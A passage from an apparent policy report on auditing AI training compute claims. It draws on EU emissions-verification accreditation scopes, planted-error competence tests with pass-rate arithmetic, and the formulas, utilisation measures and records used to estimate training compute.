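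The repeated measurements in Gujarat gave the researchers a second answer to compare with the auditor's. An evaluator at an ordinary verification has no second answer, so when an auditor finds two errors, the evaluator cannot tell whether the report contained two or twelve. If the report was clean, the evaluator learns how the auditor behaves but almost nothing about what the auditor would have caught. Evaluators can get around this by planting errors in the report.

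### Turning "understands distributed training" into a test

Distributed training means spreading one training run across many chips that work at the same time and exchange results. A verifier might well write "understands distributed training" as a criterion for compute auditors, but it has the same fault as most of the Commission's examples. To test it, an examiner could give candidates the invented developer's claim, a chip inventory and job logs showing which jobs ran on which chips and when. The examiner would first alter the logs in ways that a person who understands distributed training should notice.

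| What the candidate should understand | Planted error | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| One server holds several chips | The developer has read server-hours as chip-hours | With eight chips per server, the total is eight times too low |
| Long runs stop and restart | The same hours appear under two job numbers after a restart | The developer has counted them twice |
| Training can continue under another name | A job labelled "evaluation" saves changed parameters | The job was training, so its compute may belong in the total |
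| A log can be incomplete | Six days are missing, but the model's saved copies show progress | The candidate should ask for the missing records |

The first error, a mistaken unit, could have put the developer's total below the EU's threshold. In the original claim, 10,000 chips running for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours, or 2.7 million server-hours. If the developer had counted the 2.7 million server-hours as chip-hours, its total would have been 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^25.

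The examiner should state the counting rules in advance. Otherwise a candidate who reads the logs perfectly could lose marks over a legal question, such as whether work lost in a crash counts. Candidates should earn marks for identifying the right record, explaining the effect on the total and naming the evidence that would settle the matter. They must also lose marks for false alarms, because a candidate who marks every line as suspicious will find every error. The logs should therefore include some harmless oddities, such as a planned pause for maintenance.

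Candidates will search harder in an examination than in their normal work, because they know the files contain errors. Giving them several files, some without any errors, would reduce this effect but not remove it. So assessors should also observe candidates on a real audit.

Independent reviewers need a different version of the test. Their file would contain a complete draft opinion with faults in its reasoning, such as a circular calculation of utilisation.

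### How long the test has to be

Suppose the test has ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight. Suppose also that a candidate finds each error with the same probability *p*, and that finding one makes it no more likely that the candidate finds another. The probability of finding exactly *k* errors is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of ten. It is 45 for eight errors, 10 for nine and 1 for all ten. The probability of passing is the sum of the three results.

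| Errors found | Candidate with *p* = 0.7 | Candidate with *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 | 23.3% | 19.4% |
| Exactly 9 | 12.1% | 38.7% |
| All 10 | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| Pass (8 or more) | 38% | 93% |

The stronger candidate usually passes the test, but so do more than a third of people who miss three errors in ten. If half of the candidates were of each kind, about 29% of those who passed would be weak. California's rule of "more than 70%" would require finding eight errors out of ten on a test of this length, and California allows one retake. With a fresh set of errors each time, the retake would raise the weaker candidate's chance of passing to 62%.

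Raising the pass mark on a short test mostly moves the problem elsewhere. A longer test works better:

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Passes with *p* = 0.7 | Passes with *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 93% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 74% |
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 96% |
| 40 | 32 | 11% | 98% |
| 40 | 33 | 6% | 96% |

A test needs about forty errors to pass nearly all of the stronger candidates and fail nearly all of the weaker ones. If each error takes twenty minutes to find and explain, the test takes more than thirteen hours, or about two working days.

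A test in two stages would usually be shorter. Every candidate first looks for twenty errors. Those who find at least 18 pass immediately, and those who find 14 or fewer fail. Anyone in between looks for twenty more and needs to find at least 33 of the forty to pass. This passes 7% of the weaker candidates and 96% of the stronger ones, almost the same as the full test of forty. Only 38% of the weaker candidates and 31% of the stronger ones need the second stage.

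These figures hold only if finding one error doesn't make a candidate more likely to find another. If the ten errors were five pairs, and anyone who found one of a pair always found the other, the test would have only five independent questions, and the weaker candidate's chance of passing would rise from 38% to 53%. Examiners should therefore avoid planting several errors that the same check reveals. They should also try the test on people of known ability, because the formula treats all errors as equally hard to find, but some will turn out to be obvious and others nearly impossible.

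Each set of errors can be used only a few times before candidates start telling one another the answers, and writing forty good errors takes a long time. A small compute verifier could hardly afford to do it alone. Verifiers could share a test run by an outside body, which would also stop any of them from lowering the pass mark for its own staff. ISO/IEC 17024 is an existing international standard for bodies that certify people. European co-operation for Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* reports that the standard's new edition explains how examinations fit into a certification scheme and sets requirements for using AI in the process.

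A total score also doesn't show which errors a candidate missed. Someone could find 36 of 40 errors and still overlook the training job labelled "evaluation", the kind of omission that can change which side of a legal threshold a developer falls on. Requiring every candidate to find certain critical errors would be too harsh, because with just two such errors, 19% of the stronger candidates would fail for that reason alone. The verifier could instead question candidates about any critical errors they missed and, if they answered poorly, approve them with a recorded restriction. A restricted auditor could check chip counts and running times but could not decide alone which jobs belong in the total until they had done so successfully under supervision.

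## How emissions accreditation is limited to activity scopes

The scope of accreditation limits the whole verifier, not just one auditor as a recorded restriction does. Article 35 of the verification regulation allows a verifier to issue a report only to a company whose activity falls within the scope that an accreditation body has granted. A firm accredited only for refineries cannot give an opinion on a cement works until the accreditation body extends its scope, even if the firm has hired an excellent cement auditor.

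Because the rule applies to issuing the report, the verifier can start some of the work before it is accredited. The European Commission's June 2025 guidance on verifying fuel suppliers lets a verifier sign a contract before accreditation, provided it has already applied and is accredited before it issues the report. This is convenient but risky for the client, who may have to find another verifier just before the deadline if the accreditation body refuses accreditation.

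### The activity groups

Annex I of the regulation sorts activities into numbered groups, and each verifier's accreditation certificate lists the groups it covers. The simplified list below is based on the European Commission's 2018 text, with group 1c added from Better Regulation's *Annex I Scope of accreditation for verifiers* (2024).

| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
| 1a | Burning commercial standard fuels only, or natural gas at small and medium-sized emitters |
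| 1b | Burning any fuel |
| 1c | Supplying fuel for buildings, road transport and some other sectors |
| 2 | Refining oil |
| 3 | Making coke, roasting or sintering metal ore, making iron and steel |
| 4 | Processing ferrous and non-ferrous metals, making aluminium from scrap |
| 5 | Making primary aluminium |
| 6 | Making cement clinker, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum products |
| 7 | Making pulp, paper and cardboard |
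| 8 | Making carbon black, ammonia, bulk organic chemicals, hydrogen and soda ash |
| 9 | Making nitric acid, adipic acid and glyoxal |
| 10 | Capturing CO2 and transporting it to storage |
| 11 | Storing CO2 underground |
| 12 | Aviation |
| 98 | Data that determine a company's free allowances |
| 99 | Activities that a member state has added to the system itself |

Verifiers apply for the groups they want. On the Norwegian accreditation body's website, akkreditert.no, one verifier's list goes straight from combustion to the metal groups 3, 4 and 5. Another verifier listed there has combustion, refining, bulk chemicals and CO2 capture, but not groups 6 or 9. It can therefore verify an ammonia plant but not the nitric acid plant next door, even though the same company may well own both.

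Large sites often carry out several activities. A steelworks, for example, may have its own coke ovens, lime kiln and power station. Since Article 44 requires verifiers to be accredited for the activities they check, such a site probably needs a verifier accredited for all the relevant activity groups.

Unlike the other groups, group 98 can be used only in combination with another group. The EU gives many factories some of their allowances free, and the number depends largely on how much they produce. Verifiers check these production data too, and Article 44, in the version consolidated by EUR-Lex (2025), requires them to hold group 98 in addition to their other accreditation for this work. EA-6/03, from European co-operation for Accreditation, adds that a verifier can use group 98 only in the sectors it holds among groups 1 to 9 and 12. A verifier with groups 6 and 98 can therefore check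 a glassworks' production data but not a refinery's.

Requiring both makes sense because a company saves money by understating its emissions but gains free allowances by overstating its production. An auditor checking production data therefore has to look for errors in the opposite direction, and needs to know the industry well enough to recognise an implausible figure. EA-6/03 expects the team to understand a plant's normal production cycle and the capacity utilisation typical of its sector. The team must also be able to judge whether the plant's efficiency techniques are state of the art.

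### Why combustion has two groups

Groups 1a and 1b divide the same activity by difficulty. This distinction predates the current regulation and appears in the 2012 version of *Annex I Scope of accreditation for verifiers*. Group 1b has no restrictions, so as worded it includes everything in 1a.

Commercial standard fuels, such as heating oil and propane, are sold to tight specifications, and their energy content hardly varies, so the auditor mainly has to confirm how much the plant burned. For 10,000 tonnes of gas oil, the standard factors of 43 gigajoules per tonne and 0.0741 tonnes of CO2 per gigajoule give 31,863 tonnes of CO2. Invoices and stock records can support most of that calculation.

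Suppose another plant burns 100,000 tonnes of mixed waste. Laboratory samples show that the waste is 30% carbon and that half of that carbon comes from biomass, which the plant may be able to count as zero-emission. Each tonne of carbon produces about 3.664 tonnes of CO2, so the plant reports 100,000 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 3.664, or 54,960 tonnes. If the true biomass share were 60%, the correct figure would be 43,968 tonnes. This ten-point error in one laboratory result changes the total by a fifth, while the threshold for a material error at a plant of this size is 5%. To find the error, the auditor has to understand how the plant sampled its waste, which someone who has only checked heating-oil invoices may not understand.

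Group 1a covers natural gas only at category A and B installations, which emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year. Larger plants have to meet stricter monitoring requirements, which is presumably why they need 1b. A new firm can therefore start with easy clients, but it needs another assessment before taking on difficult ones.

### Cement, nitric acid and aviation

Most of the CO2 from a cement works comes from its limestone, which releases CO2 when heated in the kiln. An auditor can use the chemistry to check the reported emissions. Every tonne of calcium oxide formed from limestone releases 44/56, or about 0.786, tonnes of CO2. Clinker that is 65% calcium oxide should therefore account for about 0.51 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, and a little magnesium oxide brings this to roughly 0.53. If a works reports 0.45, the auditor should ask why. The figure may still be correct, because some works use slag,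 which contains calcium that has already lost its CO2. The auditor also has to know about dust that leaves the kiln, and about the waste and tyres that many works burn as fuel.

A nitric acid plant's main problem is nitrous oxide (N2O), which EU rules count as 265 times as potent as CO2. It forms when ammonia reacts with air over a catalyst, and the amount changes as the catalyst ages, so the plant measures it continuously in the waste gas. The calculation for each hour is simple:

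N2O emitted = concentration × gas flow

At 0.2 grams of N2O per cubic metre and a flow of 100,000 cubic metres an hour, the plant emits 20 kilograms of N2O an hour, equivalent to 5.3 tonnes of CO2. If the flow meter reads 10% low, the plant underreports its emissions by about half a tonne of CO2 equivalent an hour, or more than 4,000 tonnes over 8,000 operating hours. The auditor therefore needs to understand calibration, analyser drift and what the plant does when an instrument fails for six hours, and knowing how to check a limestone balance would help very little with these.

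An airline's emissions come from thousands of small sources that are never in one place. The airline works out the fuel burned on each flight from tank readings and refuelling records, then multiplies the tonnes of jet fuel by about 3.16 to get tonnes of CO2. The auditor has to check whether the flight list is complete, which flights the law covers, and whether the airline used the right density to convert litres to kilograms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1321* (2024) also requires verifiers to check that airlines attribute sustainable fuels to the right flights. The regulation defines an airline's site as the place where it manages its monitoring, so on a site visit the auditor goes to an office and examines databases.

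These differences justify separate groups. All three auditors need to know how to sample records and test controls, but even a careful auditor could miss a material error in another's industry.

### Product, process or method of measurement

In its guidance on fuel suppliers, the European Commission says it grouped activities by their complexity, processes and technical characteristics, and by the competence needed to evaluate them. The list mostly follows these criteria. Aluminium appears in two groups because smelting new metal can release perfluorocarbons (PFCs), which are very strong greenhouse gases, while melting scrap normally does not. Cement and glass share group 6. Making either one involves heating raw materials that contain carbonates, so an auditor can use much of the same chemistry for both.

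The boundaries between activity groups rarely depend on how emissions are measured. Group 9 comes close to being defined this way, since continuous measurement is central to its N2O emissions, but plants in other groups can use continuous measurement too. Under a separate rule in EA-6/03, if a verifier has clients with continuous measurement systems, the accreditation body must include one in its witness audits at least once per cycle.

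Scopes defined by process can become outdated as technology changes. The 2018 list covered hydrogen made "by reforming or partial oxidation", two methods that start from fossil fuels, so a plant that makes hydrogen from water and electricity did not fit. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2024), a draft from April of that year, dropped those words and covered hydrogen however it is made. It also changed "pig iron" to "iron" and removed the reference to pipelines from the entry on CO2 transport. According to the adopted regulation's recitals, the accreditation scopes had to match the directive, which now covered more activities. Anyone drawing scopes for AI training will need to consider this problem, because methods there change faster than in steelmaking.

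Group 98 is defined by the type of report and group 1c by a separate trading system, rather than by product or process. Annex I is a practical compromise between several principles, so it would be a mistake to copy its categories as if they all followed from one.

### Clusters for witness audits and file reviews

The accreditation body needs evidence that the verifier is competent in every activity group it is accredited for. Some of this evidence comes from witness audits, in which the body's assessors watch the verifier's staff during site visits. In a file review, the assessors read the complete records of one past verification, including the evidence that each person who worked on it was competent to do so.

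Watching a separate audit for every group would be expensive, so EA-6/03 combines groups with similar competence requirements into clusters.

| Cluster | Groups | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1a, 1b, 7 | Combustion, pulp and paper |
| B | 6 | Cement, lime, glass, ceramics and other mineral products |
| C | 2, 8 | Refining and bulk chemicals |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | Metals |
| E | 9 | Nitric acid, adipic acid and glyoxal |
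| F | 10, 11 | Carbon capture, transport and storage |
| G | 12 | Aviation |
| H | 98 | Data for free allowances |
| I | 99 | Activities added by a member state |

In each accreditation cycle of up to five years, the accreditation body must witness at least one audit in each cluster and review at least one file in each group. It must also review at least one file from group 1a or 1b every year if the verifier is accredited for either. For cluster I, it decides case by case, and it may depart from the general approach if it documents its reasons.

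Take a verifier that holds groups 1a, 1b, 2, 6, 8 and 9. Over a full five-year cycle, the minimum is as follows.

| Cluster | Groups held | Witness audits | File reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1a, 1b | 1 | 5, one each year, with each group covered at least once |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2, 8 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 groups | 4 | 9 |

Clusters reduce the number of witness audits here from six, one for each group, to four. If the verifier adds group 98, it needs one more witness audit and one more file review. The actual number of witness audits is likely to exceed four in any case, because yearly surveillance under Article 50 of the regulation includes watching staff at work.

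The accreditation body plans its assessments according to risk, based on the verifier's experience, the number of its offices and lead auditors, the complexity of its clients, and what the authorities report about its work. Each verifier must send the accreditation body a list of planned verifications by 15 November, with the places, team members and activity groups. The accreditation body can then choose which ones to assess, such as a verification of a difficult chemical plant with a new lead auditor.

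Dropping either witness audits or file reviews to save money would leave a gap, because each can catch problems the other misses. Witness audits have to be arranged, so the verifier will usually know which visit the assessors are joining and could send its best team. A file review avoids this problem because the work is already finished, but the file may not show that an auditor walked past an unrecorded fuel tank.

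The minimum is still a small sample. Suppose the verifier carries out 60 verifications a year, or 300 in the cycle. Four witness audits and nine file reviews cover at most 13 of them, about 4%. If one job in ten is poor, and the assessors choose at random and recognise every poor job they see, they have about a 75% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9^13 ≈ 0.75

The sample for a single group is much smaller. In cluster C the assessors might watch a refinery audit, leaving group 8 with one file review in five years. Even if half of the verifier's files in group 8 were poor, that review would have only a 50% chance of picking a bad one. These checks are more likely to catch a firm that is incompetent throughout than one that is weak in a single group. The accreditation body may add checks, and probably should, where a group is complex or its emissions are large.

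EA-6/03 requires a verifier to verify every installation separately rather than rely on a sample, because checking three of a company's ten plants would not support an opinion on the other seven.

### Adding and losing groups

A verifier can apply for another group at any time. It has to document its competence, and the accreditation body reviews at least one file. If the group belongs to a new cluster, a witness audit is also necessary. For example, a verifier that already works in refining can add bulk chemicals with a file review, but adding nitric acid also requires a witness audit. EA-6/03 has a special procedure for firms that have no file to review because they have no clients in the new group.

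If a verifier has carried out no verification in a group, the accreditation body must suspend, withdraw or refuse to renew its accreditation for that group by the reassessment at the latest. The verifier can keep the group only if it shows in an equivalent way that it has continued to apply its competence, for example through a related accreditation with a similar scope.

This rule stops verifiers from accumulating activity groups just for marketing. A firm that last verified a nitric acid plant six years ago may no longer have the people who understood it. But when an activity has few sites, a competent verifier can lose its accreditation for that group by losing its only client, which leaves the client's competitors with one fewer verifier to choose from.

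### Extending the list to fuel suppliers

The EU has created a second trading system, ETS2, for fuel burned in buildings, road transport and some smaller industry. Fuel suppliers report the emissions because millions of drivers and households cannot each file a report. The suppliers' verifiers need accreditation for activity group 1c.

The European Commission put this work next to combustion because it considers most of the required competence comparable. An existing verifier can extend its accreditation, and the assessment focuses on the additional expertise. The Commission recommends applying in June of the reporting year, or September at the latest, to be ready for the reports due in April. Verifiers with 1a or 1b need 1c only if they want to do this work.

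Auditing fuel suppliers is only partly comparable to auditing combustion. Both kinds of auditor need to know about fuels and their emission factors. But a fuel supplier may sell diesel through several dealers, and its auditor has to establish whether a lorry, a farm or a factory burned it. The supplier must also subtract fuel sold to installations in the original trading system, so that the same CO2 is not counted twice. This work is closer to tracing goods through invoices than to checking a boiler. Regulation 2024/1321 therefore calls for a separate scope, with specific competence criteria against which accreditation bodies can test verifiers.

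The 2022 edition of EA-6/03 does not yet assign 1c to any cluster. Cluster A is the obvious place, but a witness audit at a gas-fired power station would show little about whether an auditor can trace diesel sales. Accreditation bodies would do better to watch at least one fuel-supplier audit before treating the two kinds of audit as interchangeable.

New activities do not always need a new group. When municipal waste incinerators above 20 megawatts came under the monitoring rules, Regulation 2024/1321 applied the same verification requirements to them as to other combustion plants. Their auditors need to understand mixed waste, which group 1b already covers.

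### The carbon border levy's groups

For the carbon border levy, CBAM, the European Commission drew up a new list of activity groups based on imported goods. It matched most of them to existing emissions trading groups, so that accredited verifiers could extend their scope without starting again.

| CBAM group | Covers | Corresponding emissions trading groups |
|---|---|---|
| I | Cement, clinker and calcined clay | 1a, 1b, 6, 98 |
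| II | Hydrogen and ammonia | 1a, 1b, 8, 98 |
| III | Nitric acid | 1a, 1b, 9, 98 |
| IV | Urea and mixed fertilisers | 1a, 1b, 98 |
| V | Sintered ore, pig iron, direct reduced iron and crude steel | 1a, 1b, 3, 98 |
| VI | Ferro-alloys | 1a, 1b, 4, 98 |
| VII | Unwrought aluminium | 1a, 1b, 4, 5, 98 |
| VIII | Iron, steel and aluminium products | 1a, 1b, 4, 98 |
| L | Carbon capture, use and storage | 10, 11 |
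| LI | Imported electricity | None |
| LII | Indirect emissions | None |

The CBAM rules are unclear on whether a verifier needs all the listed groups or only some. If one were enough, a firm accredited only for 1a could apply to extend its scope to the first eight CBAM groups, including steel. The ambiguity has limited effect because the accreditation body takes existing accreditation into account but must still determine whether the verifier meets the full requirements for the extension.

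Imported electricity and indirect emissions have no counterpart in the emissions trading system. Indirect emissions come from generating the electricity a factory uses. Under the trading system the power station pays for them, so a verifier at the factory has never had to check them. For CBAM, the verifier may need to establish where the electricity came from, using evidence such as supply contracts, and experience with kilns doesn't help with that.

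The Commission therefore created separate scopes for this work. It also requires the accreditation body's own assessors to understand the evidence. An accreditation body can grant a new scope quickly, but the certificate means little if its assessors cannot recognise a bad audit. A scope for training compute would also have to be new, because there is no existing group to extend.

### Scopes and technical areas in the Clean Development Mechanism

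The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is a United Nations scheme that issued credits for projects cutting emissions in developing countries. A newer mechanism under the Paris Agreement is replacing it. The CDM accredits its verifiers, which it calls designated operational entities, for up to 16 sectoral scopes, including energy industries, chemicals, transport, waste, forestry and agriculture.

Within these scopes, the CDM's accreditation standard defines smaller technical areas, which verifiers use to qualify people and put together teams. Chemicals, for example, has a general area and another for caprolactam, nitric acid and adipic acid. The EU separates groups 8 and 9 in almost the same way, but its groups limit what the firm itself can verify. A CDM verifier could hold the whole chemicals scope and would then be responsible for sending people qualified in the right technical area.

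The CDM also links each approved calculation method to one or more sectoral scopes, so a developer's choice of method largely determines which accreditation the verifier needs. This works well only when a central body approves all the methods, rather than letting each company invent its own.

CDM verifiers must also judge how far emissions fell compared with what would have happened without the project, which nobody can measure. Someone who can read a power station's fuel meter may be unable to judge whether investors would have built a wind farm anyway. The CDM's categories should therefore not be copied directly for checking a factual total, but its division between broad scopes for firms and narrower areas for people is useful.

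### Narrow or broad scopes

Narrow scopes require a verifier to prove its competence in the work it is going to do. Clients can also see from the certificate that a firm is accredited for nitric acid and not just for "chemicals". If a firm's work is poor in one industry, the accreditation body can remove that activity group from its scope and leave the others in place.

Every additional scope costs money, though, and divides the market. Suppose a country has four nitric acid plants, each needing one verifier a year. At most four firms can work in that activity group at a time, and if one firm wins all the contracts, the others will eventually lose their accreditation for the group. The firms also need enough lead auditors to cover the compulsory breaks. Verifiers from other member states can help, but they may have the same shortage. For ETS2, the European Commission advises verifiers to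 train more auditors as lead auditors where capacity in complex sectors is low. The advice is sensible, but firms have little reason to train people for contracts they do not expect to win.

A regulator should therefore count the available verifiers before splitting a scope. In the EU it can do this from public records, because Article 76 requires accreditation bodies to publish every verifier's scope. A national total would be misleading, because firms accredited only to check gas boilers cannot verify a nitric acid plant.

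The EU's best idea here is to require accreditation for each activity group while letting the accreditation body cover several groups with one witness audit. The verifier still has to write criteria for each group and show a file from each, but nobody has to pay for a separate site visit every time.

Some groups are nevertheless very broad. A verifier could satisfy the witness requirement for group 6 at a brickworks, then issue an opinion on a large cement works that burns tyres. The scope rule allows this. A separate rule that someone on the team must know the client's technology might prevent it, but the verifier decides who that person is. Broad scopes therefore depend heavily on verifiers judging their own staff honestly, particularly in years when no assessor visits.

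A reasonable test for a boundary between scopes is whether a competent auditor from one side would be likely to miss a material error on the other. The boundary between heating oil and mixed waste easily passes this test, as does the one between cement and nitric acid. If the auditor would be unlikely to miss such an error, a separate scope mostly adds fees, and a recorded restriction on the individual auditor would deal with any small difference more cheaply.

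## Skills for checking how much computation a training run used

Anyone drafting such boundaries for compute audits has to know which errors a competent auditor might miss, and that depends on how people estimate training compute. Any good accountant could do most of the arithmetic, but it is harder to know what each number leaves out.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models give formulas for both the model estimate and the hardware estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research service, uses the same two approaches. According to the abstract in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, training compute is hard to estimate for complex model designs, and the field needs standardised methods.

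### Counting operations from the model

For most language models, the model estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters active on each token and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 comes from the two halves of each training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and the chips perform one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. In the backward pass, they work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes two operations plus four.

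For the invented claim, 6 × 260 billion × 20 trillion gives 3.12 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor needs to be able to find P, the number of parameters, in the model's configuration files and D, the number of training tokens, in the records of the data fed to the model. D counts the tokens again each time the data is repeated. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the dataset as D would get a total 164 times too low.

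P is harder to determine for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose the invented model has 20 billion parameters that every token uses and 128 experts of 15 billion each, of which 16 work on any one token. It then has 20 + 16 × 15 = 260 billion active parameters, out of 1.94 trillion in total. Using the total as P would give 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly put the developer above California's threshold. The Commission defines P as the "total number of model parameters", which is correct for dense models, where every token uses all the parameters. An auditor has to notice that the Commission offers the formula only for those models.

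The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the tokens before it. This work grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, called the context. Relative to 6 × P × D, it adds roughly

context length ÷ (12 × width)

where width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. With a width of 16,000 and a context of 8,000 tokens, attention adds about 4%, which hardly matters. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it adds about 67%. Developers often train on short texts first and long ones at the end, so the auditor has to calculate each phase separately.

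The Commission's guidelines seem to contain a mistake. A footnote allows developers to ignore attention if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Any modern language model passes that test, since it has billions of parameters and a twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. The footnote should use the model's width instead of its parameter count. An auditor who had only memorised the guidelines would miss this, because noticing it requires being able to derive the correction for attention.

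Finally, full recomputation of intermediate results adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six.

### Multiplying chips, time, peak rate and utilisation

The hardware estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip and U is utilisation. For the invented claim, 10,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 gives 3.11 × 10^25 FLOP.

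If the number of chips changed during the run, the auditor has to calculate each period separately and add the results. The auditor therefore needs to be comfortable with job logs and careful with units. The auditor also has to use the peak rate for the precision at which the chips ran, although the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Utilisation is usually the weakest input, because people are tempted to assume it. In another of its examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the model estimate, using that much compute would have taken about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Probably either 50% is far too high for such a small model or the chip-hours include other work. A competent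 auditor should make this kind of check without being asked.

### Why close agreement proves little

The two estimates for the invented claim differ by only 0.3%, but the developer supplied every input and could have chosen them to agree. It could have reported 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, by claiming 3,050 chips and 6.1 trillion tokens and leaving the other inputs unchanged. The estimates would still have agreed to within 0.3%.

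The agreement is closer than the inputs justify. A utilisation of "40%" could be from 39.5% to 40.5% before rounding, so the hardware estimate could be between 3.07 and 3.15 × 10^25. The close match may be luck, or it may come from a circular utilisation figure like the one the independent reviewer had to catch.

Agreement between estimates is much better evidence when their inputs come from different people. For instance, the data center's owner could confirm the number of chips while the auditor counts the tokens in the data files. Even then, agreement does not rule out an omitted training phase.

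### Three figures called utilisation

Engineers use at least three figures that an auditor could mistake for one another.

| Figure | What it measures | If the invented run's 40% is this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) | Only the operations the model needs, as a share of the peak | The total is 3.11 × 10^25 FLOP without recomputation |
| Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) | All operations performed, including recomputation, as a share of the peak | With full recomputation, the total without it is 2.33 × 10^25 FLOP |
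| "GPU utilisation" in monitoring software | The share of time in which the chip was running any program | The auditor cannot calculate a total from it |

With full recomputation, a quarter of the operations are repeats, so an HFU of 40% corresponds to an MFU of 30%. Many developers recompute only some of the intermediate results, so the auditor has to look up the run's recomputation setting instead of always subtracting a quarter.

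Published definitions of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) are often too loose to distinguish it from hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU). *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), for example, defines MFU as the ratio of achieved throughput to theoretical peak performance, which could also describe HFU.

Using the utilisation figure from monitoring software causes larger errors. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can still show 98%, and putting that into the formula would give 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented run. This mistake is quite likely because the Commission calls U the "average percentage of GPU utilisation".

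Utilisation also differs between training phases. The Italian model described in *EngGPT2* (2026) reached an MFU of about 8% in a middle phase of its training and stayed below 10% in its final phases. Its developers calculated the compute for each phase from that phase's own throughput, which is the right method. If they had applied a typical pre-training figure of 40% to the last 4,000 chip-hours, they would have overstated that phase about five times. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a large general dataset.)

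*EngGPT2* also contains a figure that an auditor should question. It reports that the long-context phase took "approximately 2,000 GPU hours" over about 20 hours, on up to 128 servers with 512 chips in total. Running all the chips for the whole time would have used 10,240 chip-hours. The developers may have used far fewer chips for most of the phase. But 128 servers for 20 hours is 2,560 server-hours, which is close to the reported number, so they may have counted servers instead of chips. The discrepancy is only about 3% of the project's chip-hours.

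### Spreading one run over many chips

No single chip could hold the invented model or finish its training in a reasonable time. Developers divide the work in four main ways, usually several at once:

- **Data parallelism:** several copies of the model process different data at the same time, then combine their adjustments.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share the calculations within each layer of the model.
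- **Pipeline parallelism:** different chips hold different layers, and the data pass from one chip to the next as on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism:** different chips hold different experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

The 10,000 chips in the invented run could hold 125 copies of the model, each with its layers divided into 10 pipeline stages and 8 chips sharing the work of each stage. An auditor can check the product, 125 × 10 × 8 = 10,000, against the number of chips in the job log. If the job occupied 12,000 chips, the other 2,000 may have been spares, or they may have been doing work that the claim leaves out. Expert parallelism usually reuses the chips that hold the different copies, so the auditor normally should not include it as another factor in the product.

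The arrangement also affects how to count tokens. Each copy in this example processes 160 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, so an auditor who read only one copy's log would get a total 125 times too low. The 80 chips within a copy all work on the same tokens, so adding up the tokens logged by every chip would give a total 80 times too high.

Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe how they divided the training of Apertus, an open Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, among chips in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. They always used groups of four chips for tensor parallelism, because each server had four. They changed the number of model copies and pipeline stages between training phases, and they also divided each long text among several chips.

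Utilisation varies with the number of chips, the parallelism and other settings. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes an Arabic and English model, reports between 135 and 167 trillion FLOP/s per chip across different settings. The highest rate is 24% above the lowest, so a short measurement is not enough to establish the utilisation of a whole run.

### Job logs, checkpoints and loss curves

Three kinds of record can support the inputs. The discussion below is based on how developers produce these records, because there is little published evidence on how well auditors can use them.

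An auditor can use job-scheduler logs to confirm how many chips a job held and for how long, but not what the chips calculated or how fast. A long run rarely appears in the logs as one job. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes jobs that could last at most 48 hours, each of which queued the next. At that limit, a 90-day run would appear as at least 45 jobs. The auditor has to link them all and check that none is missing.

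Checkpoints are saved copies of the model during training. The auditor can count the parameters in a checkpoint, read the number of training steps completed, and check the time between checkpoints. If the invented run processes 16 million tokens per step, it needs 1.25 million steps of about 6.2 seconds each, so checkpoints 10,000 steps apart should be about 17 hours apart. If the gap is only nine hours, the developer may have used more chips than it reported. Step numbers and file dates are easy to change, so the auditor should compare them with the scheduler's logs.

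The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and a loss curve shows it falling as training proceeds. An auditor can use the curve to find gaps, restarts and changes of data, and to check whether the run started from scratch. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. If the curve starts at 2.5, the developer almost certainly began with an already trained model. But the curve does not show how many chips the run used, and developers may leave out any stretch of training they later discarded.

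Real training records are irregular. Hernández-Cano and colleagues show that the speed of their run dipped predictably whenever the software saved a checkpoint or cleared its memory. A perfectly flat speed log would therefore give an auditor reason to ask for the raw data. They also recorded spurious training metrics late in the run, which they attribute to the training software, so an odd value doesn't prove dishonesty.

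Auditors cannot count on complete records. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on an open training system, discloses that its developers did not keep the same set of configurations, raw logs and environment details for every experiment. A developer facing an audit should have to keep the same records for every phase.

### What the European guidelines count

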